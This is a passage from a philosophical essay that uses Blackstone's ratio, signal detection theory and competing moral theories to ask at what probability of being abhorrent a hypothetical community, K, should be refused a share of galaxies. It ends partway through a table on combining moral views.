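The calculations so far take the people who come before a court as given, which Epps argues leaves out how the whole system responds to its own rules. He notes that Blackstone's principle became prominent when death was the only penalty for many crimes, and he finds no fully persuasive justification for it today. The principle may help innocent defendants less than its supporters assume, and could even make them worse off. For example, legislators might respond to frequent acquittals by lengthening sentences, so innocent people who were still convicted would serve longer. Epps concedes that it is uncertain how large such effects are.

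In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) asks which standard of proof would most improve social welfare once people adjust their behaviour to it. A low standard deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones, because people fear that a court will mistake them for harmful ones. A high standard has the opposite effects, and in some plausible settings it can even increase false convictions. For instance, if weaker deterrence led to many more crimes, the police would investigate more people and might bring more innocent ones to court.

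Kaplow also applies Blackstone's maxim to medicine. It would be absurd to say that ten sick patients should go untreated rather than one healthy patient have unnecessary surgery, whatever the disease or the operation. Doctors weigh a particular treatment's benefits to people who need it against its harms to people who don't. Kaplow considers medicine a fairly close analogy for legal rules that regulate future conduct, as the decision about K would.

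Claimants could also respond to a threshold. If the other communities announced they would exclude anyone at least 30% likely to be abhorrent, K might hide its doctrine, and harmless communities might abandon unusual convictions for fear of looking like K. A low threshold would then also harm communities that the others never excluded.

### The same comparison for claimants

Applied to value systems, Laudan's comparison is between the risk of excluding a harmless one and the risk to third parties from wrongly admitting an abhorrent one. Suppose that ten communities apply for a share and each is, like K, 30% likely to be abhorrent. On average, excluding all ten would wrong seven harmless communities, and admitting all ten would let in three abhorrent ones. To choose, the judges would need to know how much harm an abhorrent community does once it has its galaxies, which is the counterpart to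 Laudan's 1.2 further crimes. They have no earlier claimants from which to estimate this.

In a city, everyone faces both of Laudan's risks, being falsely accused and being the victim of a violent crime, so it makes sense to ask which standard of proof would leave an ordinary citizen safest. K's victims, by contrast, would be minds that K created. They run no risk of wrongful exclusion, and they would never exist if K never received its galaxies. With no fixed population to divide the number of victims by, the judges could not calculate an equivalent of 1 in 2,300 and would have to compare total harms instead.

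Even after many decisions, the judges could not rely on a count of known mistakes. That count would make exclusion look safer than it was, because an excluded community never gets the chance to show that it was harmless.

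## How do base rates and the accuracy of the evidence matter?

The threshold formula takes a probability, such as Community K's 30%, as given. That probability depends on the base rate, which is the share of all claimants that are in fact abhorrent, and on how well the evidence distinguishes abhorrent claimants from harmless ones. Signal detection theory separates these two factors from each other and from the costs of error.

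### Two overlapping curves

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* describes an observer who looks down a foggy street, hears what may be footsteps and sees what may be a human shape. In the theory, the observer combines these clues into one number, the strength of the evidence that somebody is there. The number is higher on average when somebody is there, but it varies enough that it is sometimes high when the street is empty and low when a person is approaching.

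K's judges could likewise give every claimant a score that sums up its doctrine, history and conduct. The scores of harmless claimants would form one bell curve, and the scores of abhorrent claimants would form a second with a higher average. Because the curves overlap, no score would show for certain which group a claimant belongs to, so the judges would have to choose a cut-off and exclude every claimant above it. Lowering the cut-off raises both the hit rate (the share of abhorrent claimants excluded) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless claimants excluded).

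The distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d prime"). It shows how well the score discriminates. At a d′ of 0 the curves coincide and the score is worthless. If harmless claimants average 0 and abhorrent ones average 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, d′ is 2 and the judges can choose between results like these:

| Cut-off | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Slope of the curve |
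|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 69% | 99% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 31% | 20 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. Its slope at any point is how much the hit rate rises for each percentage point added to the false-alarm rate. At a cut-off of 2.5, relaxing the standard slightly raises the hit rate twenty times as much as the false-alarm rate. At −0.5, it raises the hit rate only a twentieth as much. Better evidence raises the curve, but the judges still have to choose a point on it according to their values.

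### The best cut-off

Philosophers have long argued that scientists should demand more evidence when a mistake would do more harm, usually without working out how much more. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, use signal detection theory to supply the number. The expected cost of error is lowest at the point on the ROC curve where

slope = (odds against the condition) × (cost ratio)

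The four-outcome formula gives a threshold probability of C/(1 + C), where C is the cost ratio. This is equivalent to excluding a claimant when the odds that it is abhorrent exceed C. By Bayes' theorem, those odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claimant is abhorrent than if it is harmless. The likelihood ratio is also the slope of the ROC curve at the claimant's score. The judges should therefore exclude a claimant when its likelihood ratio exceeds C times the prior odds against abhorrence. The base rate doesn't change the threshold probability, but it does change how strong the evidence must be to reach it.

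Kaivanto and Steel illustrate this with tuberculosis. They take their cost ratio of 1 to 400 from a 1971 study in which Lusted asked physicians about the value of correct diagnoses and the cost of wrong ones. They apply this ratio, and a test with a d′ of 1, to three populations.

| Population | Prevalence | Slope | False-alarm rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.05% | 5.00 | 1.6% | 14% |
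| Romania | 0.12% | 2.12 | 10% | 40% |
| Lusaka province, Zambia | 0.87% | 0.28 | 78% | 96% |

Recomputing the false-alarm rates from the slopes gives 1.7%, 10.5% and 77.5%, so the published figures are slightly off, but the pattern is the same. With the same costs and the same test, the best policy would give a positive result to about one in sixty healthy Americans and more than three in four healthy Zambians.

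The Zambian figure makes sense once we convert the cost ratio into a threshold. At 1 to 400, doctors should act on any probability above about 0.25%. The average person in Lusaka exceeds that before taking the test, so the test is mainly useful there for clearing people. The same could be true of claimants. If 5% of them were abhorrent and wrongful inclusion were more than nineteen times as bad as wrongful exclusion, the judges would have to exclude every claimant they knew nothing about.

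### Sorting ten thousand claimants

Suppose again that 5% of claimants are abhorrent, so that the odds against abhorrence are 19 to 1, and that the judges' evidence has a d′ of 2. For two bell curves of equal width, with the harmless average at 0, Landy derives the cut-off from the slope:

cut-off = d′/2 + ln(slope)/d′

If wrongful exclusion is ten times as costly as wrongful inclusion, the slope must be 19 × 10 = 190. The natural logarithm of 190 is about 5.25, so the cut-off is 1 + 5.25/2, or about 3.62. Only about 0.015% of harmless claimants score that high. Abhorrent claimants average 2, so the cut-off is 1.62 above their average, and about 5% of them exceed it.

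If the costs are reversed, the slope is 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 and the cut-off falls to 1 + 0.64/2, or 1.32. About 9% of harmless claimants and 75% of abhorrent ones score above this. With 9,500 harmless claimants and 500 abhorrent ones, the judges would exclude about 890 harmless claimants and 380 abhorrent ones, so about 70% of those excluded would be harmless.

A one-to-ten cost ratio treats wrongly admitting an abhorrent value system as ten times as bad as wrongly excluding an acceptable one, which puts the cut-off for exclusion at a 9% chance of being abhorrent. The claimants above that cut-off are 30% likely to be abhorrent on average, so about seven in ten exclusions would be wrongful. Anyone who learned this afterwards might conclude that the judges had been reckless, but the cut-off is right if the cost ratio is right. People who cannot accept so many wrongful exclusions have a reason to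 doubt that they really believe the ratio is one to ten.

At the ten-to-one cost ratio, the judges would exclude about 26 of the 500 abhorrent claimants in a pool of 10,000, along with one or two harmless ones. This would reduce the expected cost of error by only 2 or 3 percent compared with admitting everyone unexamined. Examining claimants would therefore make little difference at that cost ratio when abhorrent claimants are this rare.

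A d′ of 2 is also generous. Scurich, John and Burns, in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, reproduce a list of values for real tests, most of which lie between 1 and 2. The PSA test for prostate cancer reaches 2.0, polygraphs 1.5 to 2.7, tornado forecasts 1.0 and eyewitness identification of faces 0.8. The entry closest to K's case may be the United States Navy's use of an aptitude test to predict how well recruits will do their jobs, since it concerns future conduct. Its d′ is only 0.6 to 0.8. The accuracy of the evidence makes a great difference to what the judges could achieve:

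| d′ | Ten to one: false alarms | Ten to one: hits | One to ten: false alarms | One to ten: hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost none | about 1 in a million | 13% | 44% |
| 2 | 0.015% | 5% | 9% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 40% | 4% | 90% |

At ten to one, improving the evidence from a d′ of 2 to 3 makes wrongful exclusions about four times as common. With the better evidence, the judges can identify enough abhorrent claimants to make exclusion worthwhile, but they also exclude a few more harmless ones. Kaivanto and Steel prove more generally that better evidence need not reduce both kinds of error. Someone who cared only about avoiding wrongful exclusions would have a reason to prefer worse evidence, which is a good argument against making that the only goal.

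They also say that the base rate has much more influence than the costs, and that a sufficiently small base rate makes any change in the costs inconsequential. This is true of the error rates. If only one claimant in a thousand were abhorrent, judges with a d′ of 2 would catch about 10% of them even at a cost ratio of one to ten. But the odds and the cost ratio have equal weight in the condition, so a tenfold change in either moves the cut-off by the same amount. The base rate has more influence in medicine partly because prevalence can vary so widely from one population to another. For value systems, the costs are so disputed that they could easily vary more than the base rate does.

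### What K's 30% requires

If 5% of claimants are abhorrent, the odds that K is abhorrent start at 1 to 19. A probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7. Dividing 3/7 by 1/19 gives about 8.1, so to reach 30%, the evidence about K must be roughly eight times as likely if K is abhorrent as if it is harmless.

With a d′ of 2, K's score would then be about 2.05, slightly above the average for abhorrent claimants. Only about 2% of harmless claimants would score that high. K could therefore look like a typical abhorrent community and still be 70% likely to be harmless, because harmless communities are nineteen times as common.

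The same evidence would give K a different probability if the base rate were different. At a base rate of 1%, K's probability would be about 8%, and the judges should admit it even at a cost ratio of one to ten. At a base rate of 20%, it would be 67%, enough to exclude K if the two errors were equally costly. Nobody knows the true base rate, and the survey on creating hell is a poor guide to it. The base rate also depends on which claimants the judges count as comparable. Whether they may hold the record of similar communities against K is a moral question as well as a statistical one.

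### Reading the costs off a practice

Kaivanto and Steel also run the calculation backwards, which they call reverse engineering. Given a cut-off that people already use, a base rate and a d′, we can solve for the cost ratio that would make the cut-off optimal:

cost ratio = slope / (odds against the condition)

Kaivanto and Steel's main example is the convention that a scientific result counts as statistically significant if it would arise less than 5% of the time by chance. With a d′ of 2, a false-alarm rate of 5% corresponds to a slope of 3.63. If a field's hypotheses are false twice as often as they are true, the convention implies that a false positive is about 1.8 times as bad as a false negative. If they are false ten times as often, it implies that a false negative is almost three times as bad as a false positive. They add that these relative weights would justify the convention,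 but may not have led anyone to adopt it.

A council that has been judging claimants for some time might exclude 1% of the harmless ones, again with a d′ of 2. Its slope would be about 14. If 20% of claimants are abhorrent, the council acts as if wrongful exclusion were 3.5 times as bad as wrongful inclusion. If 1% are abhorrent, it acts as if wrongful inclusion were seven times as bad as wrongful exclusion. Its members could use this calculation to discover that they had been applying a ratio none of them would defend, but only if they knew the base rate.

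The method can also expose unequal treatment. Tuberculosis can be up to 17 times as common in American prisons as in the general population. Kaivanto and Steel argue that if doctors apply the general population's cut-off to prisoners, we can interpret this as placing a lower value on prisoners' lives. The prisoners go untreated even if the doctors just didn't think about prevalence.

### No cases with known answers

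All these calculations require the two curves, which medicine gets from patients whose condition is eventually known. To calibrate a test, researchers take a representative sample, establish who has the disease by the best available method, sometimes dissection after death, and compare the scores of the sick and the healthy. The main obstacle to applying signal detection theory to value systems is that no such set of cases exists.

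Other fields also struggle to find cases with known answers. For airline passengers, Scurich and colleagues suggest using FBI reports of suspicious behaviour, but admit that such data may be hard to find. Even with that data, a score that predicted the reports would predict who arouses suspicion rather than who is dangerous. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) reports that three specialists classified 748 images of white blood cells as abnormal or not, and all three agreed on only 547. But doctors can eventually check many such disagreements against how the disease develops, which doesn't depend on what the specialists think.

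K's judges don't know how claimants behave once they have galaxies, but human history offers a partial substitute. The judges could count how many of the movements that announced a cruel doctrine before gaining power later acted on it. The substitute is only partial because those movements ruled small territories among neighbours who could resist them, and they punished people who already existed.

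The judges also couldn't learn the hit rate or the false-alarm rate from their own experience, because both depend on what the excluded claimants would have done. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes the same difficulty in bail decisions, where only defendants whom a judge releases can fail to return to court. K's judges could learn how high-scoring claimants behave by admitting some of them at random, at the risk of letting the torture happen. Giving those claimants a very small share first would be safer, but a patient K might behave well until it received the rest.

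We also lack an answer to which conduct is intolerable, and we could not get one from any record of what claimants did. The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in 1998 that we cannot calibrate moral and other philosophical intuitions the way astronomers calibrated the telescope, by pointing it at things whose size and shape they already knew. As Irikefe explains the argument in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, we would need a way to know the truth without relying on intuition, and anyone who had one would no longer need the intuitions.

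Irikefe replies that this standard would also disqualify eyesight. An optician can test our vision only by relying on their own, which somebody else had to test in the same way. Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues proposed a more modest method, which starts from a limited set of judgements that we have reason to trust and uses an account of how those judgements work to extend that trust to new cases. They doubted that philosophers could do this yet, but Irikefe thinks philosophers can if they stick to situations that could easily arise in the actual world.

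K is hard to place under that restriction. Creating minds in order to punish them across two hundred million galaxies is about as far from everyday life as a case can be, but the judgement that torturing them is wrong seems to be the same one we make about ordinary cruelty. We have as much reason to trust it as any moral judgement. The modest method may therefore work for the worst claimants. It is much less promising for communities whose way of life merely looks repellent or pointless to their neighbours, which is where the judges would most need to know their error rate.

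The philosopher Jesper Ryberg raises a related doubt about moral experts. A chess player finds out who won, but a philosopher who rejects a theory because of its counterintuitive implications doesn't later find out whether the rejection was correct. In *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, Rini replies that Ryberg's criteria for expertise are too strict, since they would rule out experts in physics, medicine and law. This reply may show that some people could be better moral judges than others, but to estimate d′ we would still need to know how often the better judges are wrong.

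Moral verdicts that later generations reversed might provide the missing answers. Past societies persecuted religious minorities we now consider harmless and accepted slaveholding, which we now consider an atrocity. The judges could collect such cases, hide the later verdicts, and test whether their scoring method reaches them. A method that failed this test would be hard to trust.

If a method were tested against moral verdicts that we have since reversed, passing would show only that it agrees with us. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that most societies have been guilty of serious wrongs without knowing it, so ours probably is too. The Romans, in one of Williams's examples, thought themselves civilised because they had given up human sacrifice, while they still kept slaves and crucified people. If they had calibrated a test on the verdicts they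 had reversed, slaveholders would have passed it. Such a test would also count every mistake that nobody has noticed yet as a correct verdict. Reversed verdicts can therefore give us a reason to assume a low d′, because they show that moral judgement often fails, but we cannot use them to estimate its value.

Without known answers, the judges would also get no feedback, which can push people's cut-offs in the wrong direction. As abhorrent claimants become rarer, the cut-off for excluding one should rise. In one experiment in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), participants acting as an ethics board reviewed 240 research proposals and rejected more of the ambiguous ones when clearly unethical proposals became rare. Lyu and colleagues found that people classifying blood cells became more cautious about calling a cell abnormal as abnormal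 cells became rarer, but only if they learned after each answer whether it was right. Judges who had already excluded most of the abhorrent claimants might start to find communities abhorrent that they would once have admitted.

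## What cost ratio does each moral view imply?

Judges who put the cost ratio at ten to one should admit Community K, and judges who put it at one to ten should exclude it. To defend either ratio, they need a moral view about how much each of the four possible outcomes is worth. The table gives examples from three families of views.

| | Suffering-focused ethics | Total utilitarianism | Rights-based ethics |
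|---|---|---|---|
| Correct admission | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrongful exclusion | −1 | 0.5 | −100 |
| Correct exclusion | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrongful inclusion | −100 | −1 | −1 |
| Cost ratio | 1 to 99 | 1 to 3 | 100 to 1 |
| Threshold | 1% | 25% | 99% |
| Community K, at 30% | Exclude | Exclude | Admit |

These numbers and the other values assigned to outcomes below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, but writing them down makes it easier to see which assumptions produce a verdict. Each column has its own unit, so a loss of 1 under one view may not be as serious as a loss of 1 under another.

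### Suffering-focused ethics

Suffering-focused views prioritize reducing suffering over creating happiness. On the mildest of them, which Knutsson (2017) calls weak negative utilitarianism, pleasure and pain both matter but pain matters more. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Magnus Vinding defends the stronger view that happiness can never outweigh suffering. Vinding compares failing to create unneeded happiness to a victimless crime.

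The table uses the stronger view. If the others exclude a harmless K, the loss of the happiness K would have created does not count as a cost. The only cost is the suffering that the exclusion causes, through the misery of K's members and any fighting that follows. The table sets this suffering at 1 whether or not K is abhorrent. If the torture K would inflict is a hundred times worse, the threshold is 1%.

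More generally, if exclusion causes suffering *e* in either case, the threshold is *e*/100. The judges should therefore admit K only if excluding it would cause at least 30% as much suffering as K would cause by torturing the minds it created.

Some people who hold suffering-focused views think exclusion would do far more damage than the immediate conflict. Tomasik argues this in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014). He recommends helping other value systems when this requires little sacrifice, because other groups remember how we treated them and because norms of tolerance make a peaceful future with less suffering more likely. He thinks people who mainly want less suffering should accept other people's ambitions to colonise space if the colonisers work harder to reduce the suffering this would involve. If the judges excluded K on a 30% suspicion,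 other communities might start arming themselves in case they were next.

Tomasik uses two clubs that promote rival text editors at a university fair to illustrate the benefits of cooperation. Each can help organise the fair, which attracts visitors for both, or work on its own booth. If both help, each gets 20 sign-ups. If both work on their booths, each gets 15. If only one helps, it gets 10 and its rival gets 25. Each club considers the other's editor harmful, so it scores an outcome as its own sign-ups minus half of the other's. Whatever the other club does, each still scores higher by working on its own booth. But both clubs prefer the outcome where both help, which scores 10 for each, to the one where neither does, which scores 7.5.

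That result depends on how harmful each club thinks the other is. If each club counted a rival's sign-up as a loss of a full point, mutual help and mutual neglect would both be worth 0. If each counted it as a loss of two points, mutual help would be worth −20 and mutual neglect −15, so the clubs would do better not to cooperate. An abhorrent K would be much more like the two-point rival, because a suffering-focused judge would most want to prevent what K valued most.

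Tomasik makes a similar point about compromise in general. In one of his examples, animal welfarists and deep ecologists can each expect a value of 50 from fighting for control, but 60 for certain from compromising. This works because the welfarists can choose the ways of reducing wild animals' suffering that least disturb what the ecologists care about. People who want to minimise suffering and people who want to inflict it for its own sake have no such room for agreement.

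The case for cooperation is therefore much stronger if K is harmless. It also gives the judges a good reason to care what other communities would conclude from an exclusion. But Tomasik advises withdrawing help from groups that don't cooperate in return, and the others could no longer do that if K had already taken its galaxies out of everyone's reach.

### Total utilitarianism

A total utilitarian judge, who counts happiness in an outcome's favour and suffering against it, needs to know what would become of the galaxies if K didn't get them. Let K's harmless use of its share be worth 1, its abhorrent use −*h*, and the use that the others would make of the same galaxies *a*. Exclusion is then worth *a* whether or not K is abhorrent, and the four-outcome formula gives:

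threshold = (1 − *a*) / [(1 − *a*) + (*a* + *h*)] = (1 − *a*) / (1 + *h*)

| | *a* = 0 (galaxies stay empty) | *a* = 0.2 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 1 | 50% | 40% | 25% | 5% |
| *h* = 10 | 9% | 7% | 5% | 0.9% |
| *h* = 100 | 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

If K's abhorrent use would be as bad as its harmless use would be good, admitting K has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. K should then get its share only if the others would produce a value of less than 0.4 from the same galaxies. If *h* is greater than about 2.3, the judges should exclude K even if the galaxies would otherwise stay empty.

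The formula no longer gives a valid probability if the others would use the galaxies better than a harmless K would. If *a* is 1.2, excluding a harmless K improves the world by 0.2. With *h* = 1, the threshold is −10%, which here means that the judges should exclude K whatever the probability that it is harmful, even zero. For the judge who opposed all exclusions, a negative threshold meant never excluding K.

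This may well be the normal case for a total utilitarian. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) includes an illustration, developed with Moorhouse, in which one utilitarian view values a pleasant, familiar kind of utopia at only 0.0001 of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. If a harmless K would build the familiar utopia and its neighbours would use every galaxy as well as possible, *a* would be 10,000. The neighbours would then want K's galaxies even if they were certain that K was harmless, and they would want nearly everyone else's for the same reason.

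At that point the judges are giving the galaxies to whoever would produce the most wellbeing, rather than weighing two kinds of error. Refusing a harmless K is correct under their moral view, so better evidence about K's intentions wouldn't change their decision. A community that loses its share this way might reasonably complain that nobody had accused it of being abhorrent.

The judges' evidence could matter again if exclusion caused a conflict. If the conflict destroys value *c*, the value of exclusion falls to *a* − *c* and the threshold becomes (1 − *a* + *c*)/(1 + *h*). The threshold is positive whenever the conflict destroys more value than the others would gain by taking a harmless K's galaxies. Even when *a* is 10,000, a war that wasted as many galaxies as K had asked for would cancel the gain. A total utilitarian may therefore have good reason to respect K's claim, because fighting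 over it would be so wasteful.

### How bad could K's use be?

The value of *h* depends partly on how much suffering a galaxy could produce relative to happiness. Carl Shulman's 2012 essay *Are Pain and Pleasure Equally Energy-Efficient?* compares two hypothetical uses of matter, hedonium and dolorium. The EA Forum's *Hedonium* defines hedonium as an arrangement of resources that produces as much pleasure as possible, and dolorium is the equivalent for pain. By default, Shulman expected the best hardware for each to produce equal amounts per unit of energy.

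Human experience may suggest otherwise, because our worst pains seem stronger than our best pleasures. Shulman's explanation was that evolution favored this imbalance because a deadly injury reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than a single sex act increases it. Artificially designed minds would not need to have it.

Even if Shulman is right, *h* need not be 1. It would be 1 if a harmless K produced happiness as efficiently as an abhorrent K produced suffering, but a harmless K would probably build an ordinary society. On the view that a familiar utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best future, the worst feasible future is worth −1. If K would produce one of these two futures, *h* would be 10,000. With *a* at 0.5, the threshold would be about 0.005%, or one in twenty thousand.

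K may not be very efficient at causing suffering either. Punishment under K might require complete persons who understand what is happening to them, and each could need as much energy as a citizen of an ordinary society. *h* could therefore depend more on K's idea of punishment than on the limits of physics.

Knutsson doubts that Shulman's comparison is meaningful. He thinks we can't compare the energy efficiency of pleasure and pain without first defining a unit of each, just as we couldn't for fear and pride. One proposal defines the unit as the smallest difference that a subject can notice, but a machine built to experience as many of these differences as possible might not seem to be suffering very badly. Knutsson adds that even if the finished machines were equally efficient, the ones that produced pain might be easier to build.

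Vinding objects that Shulman assumes, without defending it, that pleasure and pain can be produced with equal efficiency. Vinding also argues that intense suffering could persist in a competitive future because it motivates those who feel it. But neither objection shows that pain would take fewer resources to produce than pleasure, so equal efficiency seems a reasonable provisional guess for anyone who thinks the two can be measured in common units.

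A weak negative utilitarian could accept equal efficiency and still give a unit of pain more moral weight than a unit of pleasure. Allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is right, MacAskill estimates that bads such as suffering deserve roughly four to ten times the weight of goods such as happiness. If K would produce equal amounts of either, *h* would be between 4 and 10, and with *a* at 0.5 the threshold would be between 10% and about 5%. On these figures the judges should exclude K, even without an especially suffering-focused view.

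### Rights-based ethics

Rights-based views forbid some ways of treating people even when treating them that way would produce better results overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls these rules agent-centred constraints. A constraint against killing, for example, forbids killing one person even to prevent several other killings.

If the others excluded a harmless K, they would wrong it themselves, whereas if they admitted an abhorrent K, K would wrong its victims. Someone who thinks the first wrong is a hundred times worse should exclude K only if it is more than 100/101, or about 99%, likely to be abhorrent, and so should admit it. But they should then also admit a community that was 95% likely to fill its galaxies with torture, and I doubt many defenders of rights would accept that.

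They don't have to, because the minds K might create would have rights too. Those minds don't exist yet, but K would violate their rights as soon as it created and tortured them. If the others knowingly gave K the means to do this, they might share responsibility for it. If they consider this complicity as serious as wronging K, both errors cost 100 and the threshold falls to 50%.

The threshold may fall much further if wrongs to different people add up. With a thousand victims, wrongful inclusion would cost 100,000 and the threshold would be about 0.1%. But if exclusion wrongs each of K's members separately, those wrongs add up too, and K could have a great many members. Some defenders of rights refuse to add up wrongs this way and could keep the 50% threshold however many victims there were.

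K's right to the galaxies also needs a defence. Nobody in K lives in them or made them, so refusing K a share is different from taking away its home. K may have a right to be treated like the other claimants, but the 100 in the table is based on the assumption that violating this right is extremely serious. Someone who thought K was only missing out on a benefit would choose a much smaller number.

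### Absolute prohibitions

Some defenders of rights think certain wrongs are never permissible, so they would reject any finite cost for those wrongs. An absolute ban on excluding harmless communities is easy to apply when K is certainly harmless. Huemer (*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, 2010) considers three ways of extending such bans to uncertain cases and argues that none works.

If the ban covers any chance of excluding a harmless community, the judges can never exclude anyone, since they are never completely certain. If it covers only cases where they are certain the community is harmless, it never applies. The remaining option is to limit how much risk is acceptable. Huemer's example is the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that knowingly punishing an innocent person is always wrong. A court that tolerated no risk of punishing the innocent could not punish anyone, but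 one that tolerated some risk would almost certainly punish an innocent person eventually.

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) raises a problem for setting a limit on the acceptable risk of doing something absolutely forbidden. In its example, two skiers are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop a skier is to shoot them. Shooting a skier who intends to kill is permissible, but shooting one who doesn't realise the danger is absolutely forbidden. The risk of shooting an innocent skier may be below the limit for each shot but above it for both together.

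The same thing can happen with claimants. Suppose the judges may accept at most a 10% risk of excluding a harmless community, and two claimants are each 94% likely to be abhorrent. Excluding either one carries a 6% risk. If the two cases are independent, excluding both carries a risk of 1 − 0.94², or about 12%. The judges could then exclude either claimant but not both. Applying the limit to each decision separately would avoid this result, but the judges would then be allowed to exclude both claimants in two separate votes and not in a single vote.

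In a reply reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch would apply the limit separately to each person whose rights are at risk. The judges could then exclude both claimants, however they voted. Huemer objects that a decision-maker could then expose many people to risks just below the limit, even if at least one of them would almost certainly be wronged, but could not expose a single person to a risk just above it.

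Any particular limit can also seem arbitrary. Tarsney derives one from stochastic dominance in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. In Tarsney's example, someone who may have promised to help a friend paint her house has been given tickets to a big game. Keeping a promise has infinite positive value and breaking one has infinite negative value. The game is worth 20, and painting without having promised is worth 5.

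If the person did promise, painting is worth at least 20, because keeping the promise is worth more than any game. The game is worth 20 only if there was no promise. So when a promise is at least 50% likely, painting is at least as likely as the game to be worth 20 or more. Painting is also more likely to be worth at least 5, because it is worth that much with or without a promise. The person therefore ought to paint, and the 50% threshold comes from the structure of the choice.

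If the others have an absolute duty to admit a harmless K, and excluding an abhorrent K has only finite value, the same reasoning requires them to admit K whenever it is at least 50% likely to be harmless. K is 70% likely to be harmless, so it would get its galaxies. But the duty would not protect a community that was 60% likely to be abhorrent, whereas a finite cost ratio of 100 to 1 would easily protect it. An absolute duty can therefore give weaker protection under uncertainty than a very large finite cost.

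Another way to make a ban absolute is to cap the good that breaking it could do. In the encyclopedia's example, saving any number of lives is worth at most 100, while killing an innocent person is a loss of 1,000. Killing an innocent person for certain is then always wrong, but a risk of up to 10% can be justified. If excluding an abhorrent K could be worth at most 100 and excluding a harmless one were a loss of 1,000, the threshold would be at least 1,000/1,100, or 91%, the same as under Blackstone's ratio. The drawback is that once K's torture had reached the cap, further victims would make no difference to the decision.

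### Threats and easily satisfied views

K could also do harm by threatening to use its galaxies in ways its neighbours abhor. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob thinks the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. If he gives in, she uses the resources for something he doesn't value.

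MacAskill gives an example in which executed threats use 1% of all resources. If bads and goods have equal weight, the worst threats reduce the value of the future only from 100% to 98%. If bads weigh a hundred times as much, the good 99% is worth 99, the bad 1% is worth −100, and the future as a whole is worse than nothing. K is asking for the same share, 1% of the reachable galaxies, so on the same assumptions the harm from admitting an abhorrent K could outweigh all the good the other communities did.

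An abhorrent K would also be unusually good at making threats. To carry out a threat, Alice would have to spend resources on cruelty that she doesn't want for its own sake, so Bob might suspect she is bluffing. K would enjoy carrying out its threat, so its neighbours would have every reason to believe it. They could lose many of their galaxies to K's demands even if K never tortured anyone. In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that preventing such threats is worth considerable effort, even if it requires sacrifices. This supports a lower threshold for excluding K, except where K could make the same threats without a share.

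Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that some views can be almost fully satisfied with very few resources, such as the view of the majority who would be content with the Milky Way. Even a total utilitarian who would make better use of that one galaxy could easily decide that it wasn't worth fighting over. The benefits of peace don't necessarily shrink with the claimant's share, so they may quickly outweigh any gain from excluding peaceful claimants who want little.

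But granting a small share risks little only if its possible misuse is also minor, and on some views even a very small amount of misuse would be disastrous. MacAskill describes a view that adds up goods and bads separately and limits how much each can count. Suppose a familiar utopia around one star takes the goods at least halfway to their limit, and the view treats bads in the same way. If one star system out of 10²² were bad and all the others were good, the future would still achieve less than half of its possible value. For a judge with this view, excluding a harmless K would lose almost no value, because the other communities would bring the goods close to their limit anyway. The threshold would therefore be close to zero, even if K's share were only one galaxy.

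## Can the ratios of rival moral views be combined?

On a suffering-focused view the judges should probably exclude Community K, but on a rights-based view they should probably admit it. Many judges would find some truth in both views. Even if they knew every fact about K, they could still not know what to do, because they would be unsure how bad each mistake is. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty.

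In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that we should treat uncertainty about morality much like uncertainty about facts. They propose maximising expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for choosing it. We multiply the choiceworthiness of an option on each moral theory by our credence in that theory (how confident we are that it is true), add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. An unlikely theory can still determine which option is best if much more is at stake on it. Suppose we are 51% confident that an act is permissible and 49% confident that it is gravely wrong, while the alternative is at worst slightly wrong. It would be reckless to go ahead just because the act is probably permissible.

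### Why averaging needs a common unit

Within a single theory, the unit used to measure error costs doesn't matter, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. But when we average costs across theories, the threshold also depends on which unit we use for each theory.

Suppose the judges divide their credence among three theories, one of which treats the two errors alike.

| | Credence | Cost of wrongful exclusion | Cost of wrongful inclusion | Threshold |
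|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused | 0.3 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Rights-based | 0.3 | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| Even-handed | 0.4 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The average cost of wrongful exclusion is 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 34.3. The average cost of wrongful inclusion is also 34.3, so the combined threshold is 50%. The next table shows the effect of multiplying both of one theory's costs by ten.

| | Average cost of wrongful exclusion | Average cost of wrongful inclusion | Threshold | Community K, at 30% |
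|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs as given | 34.3 | 34.3 | 50% | Admit |
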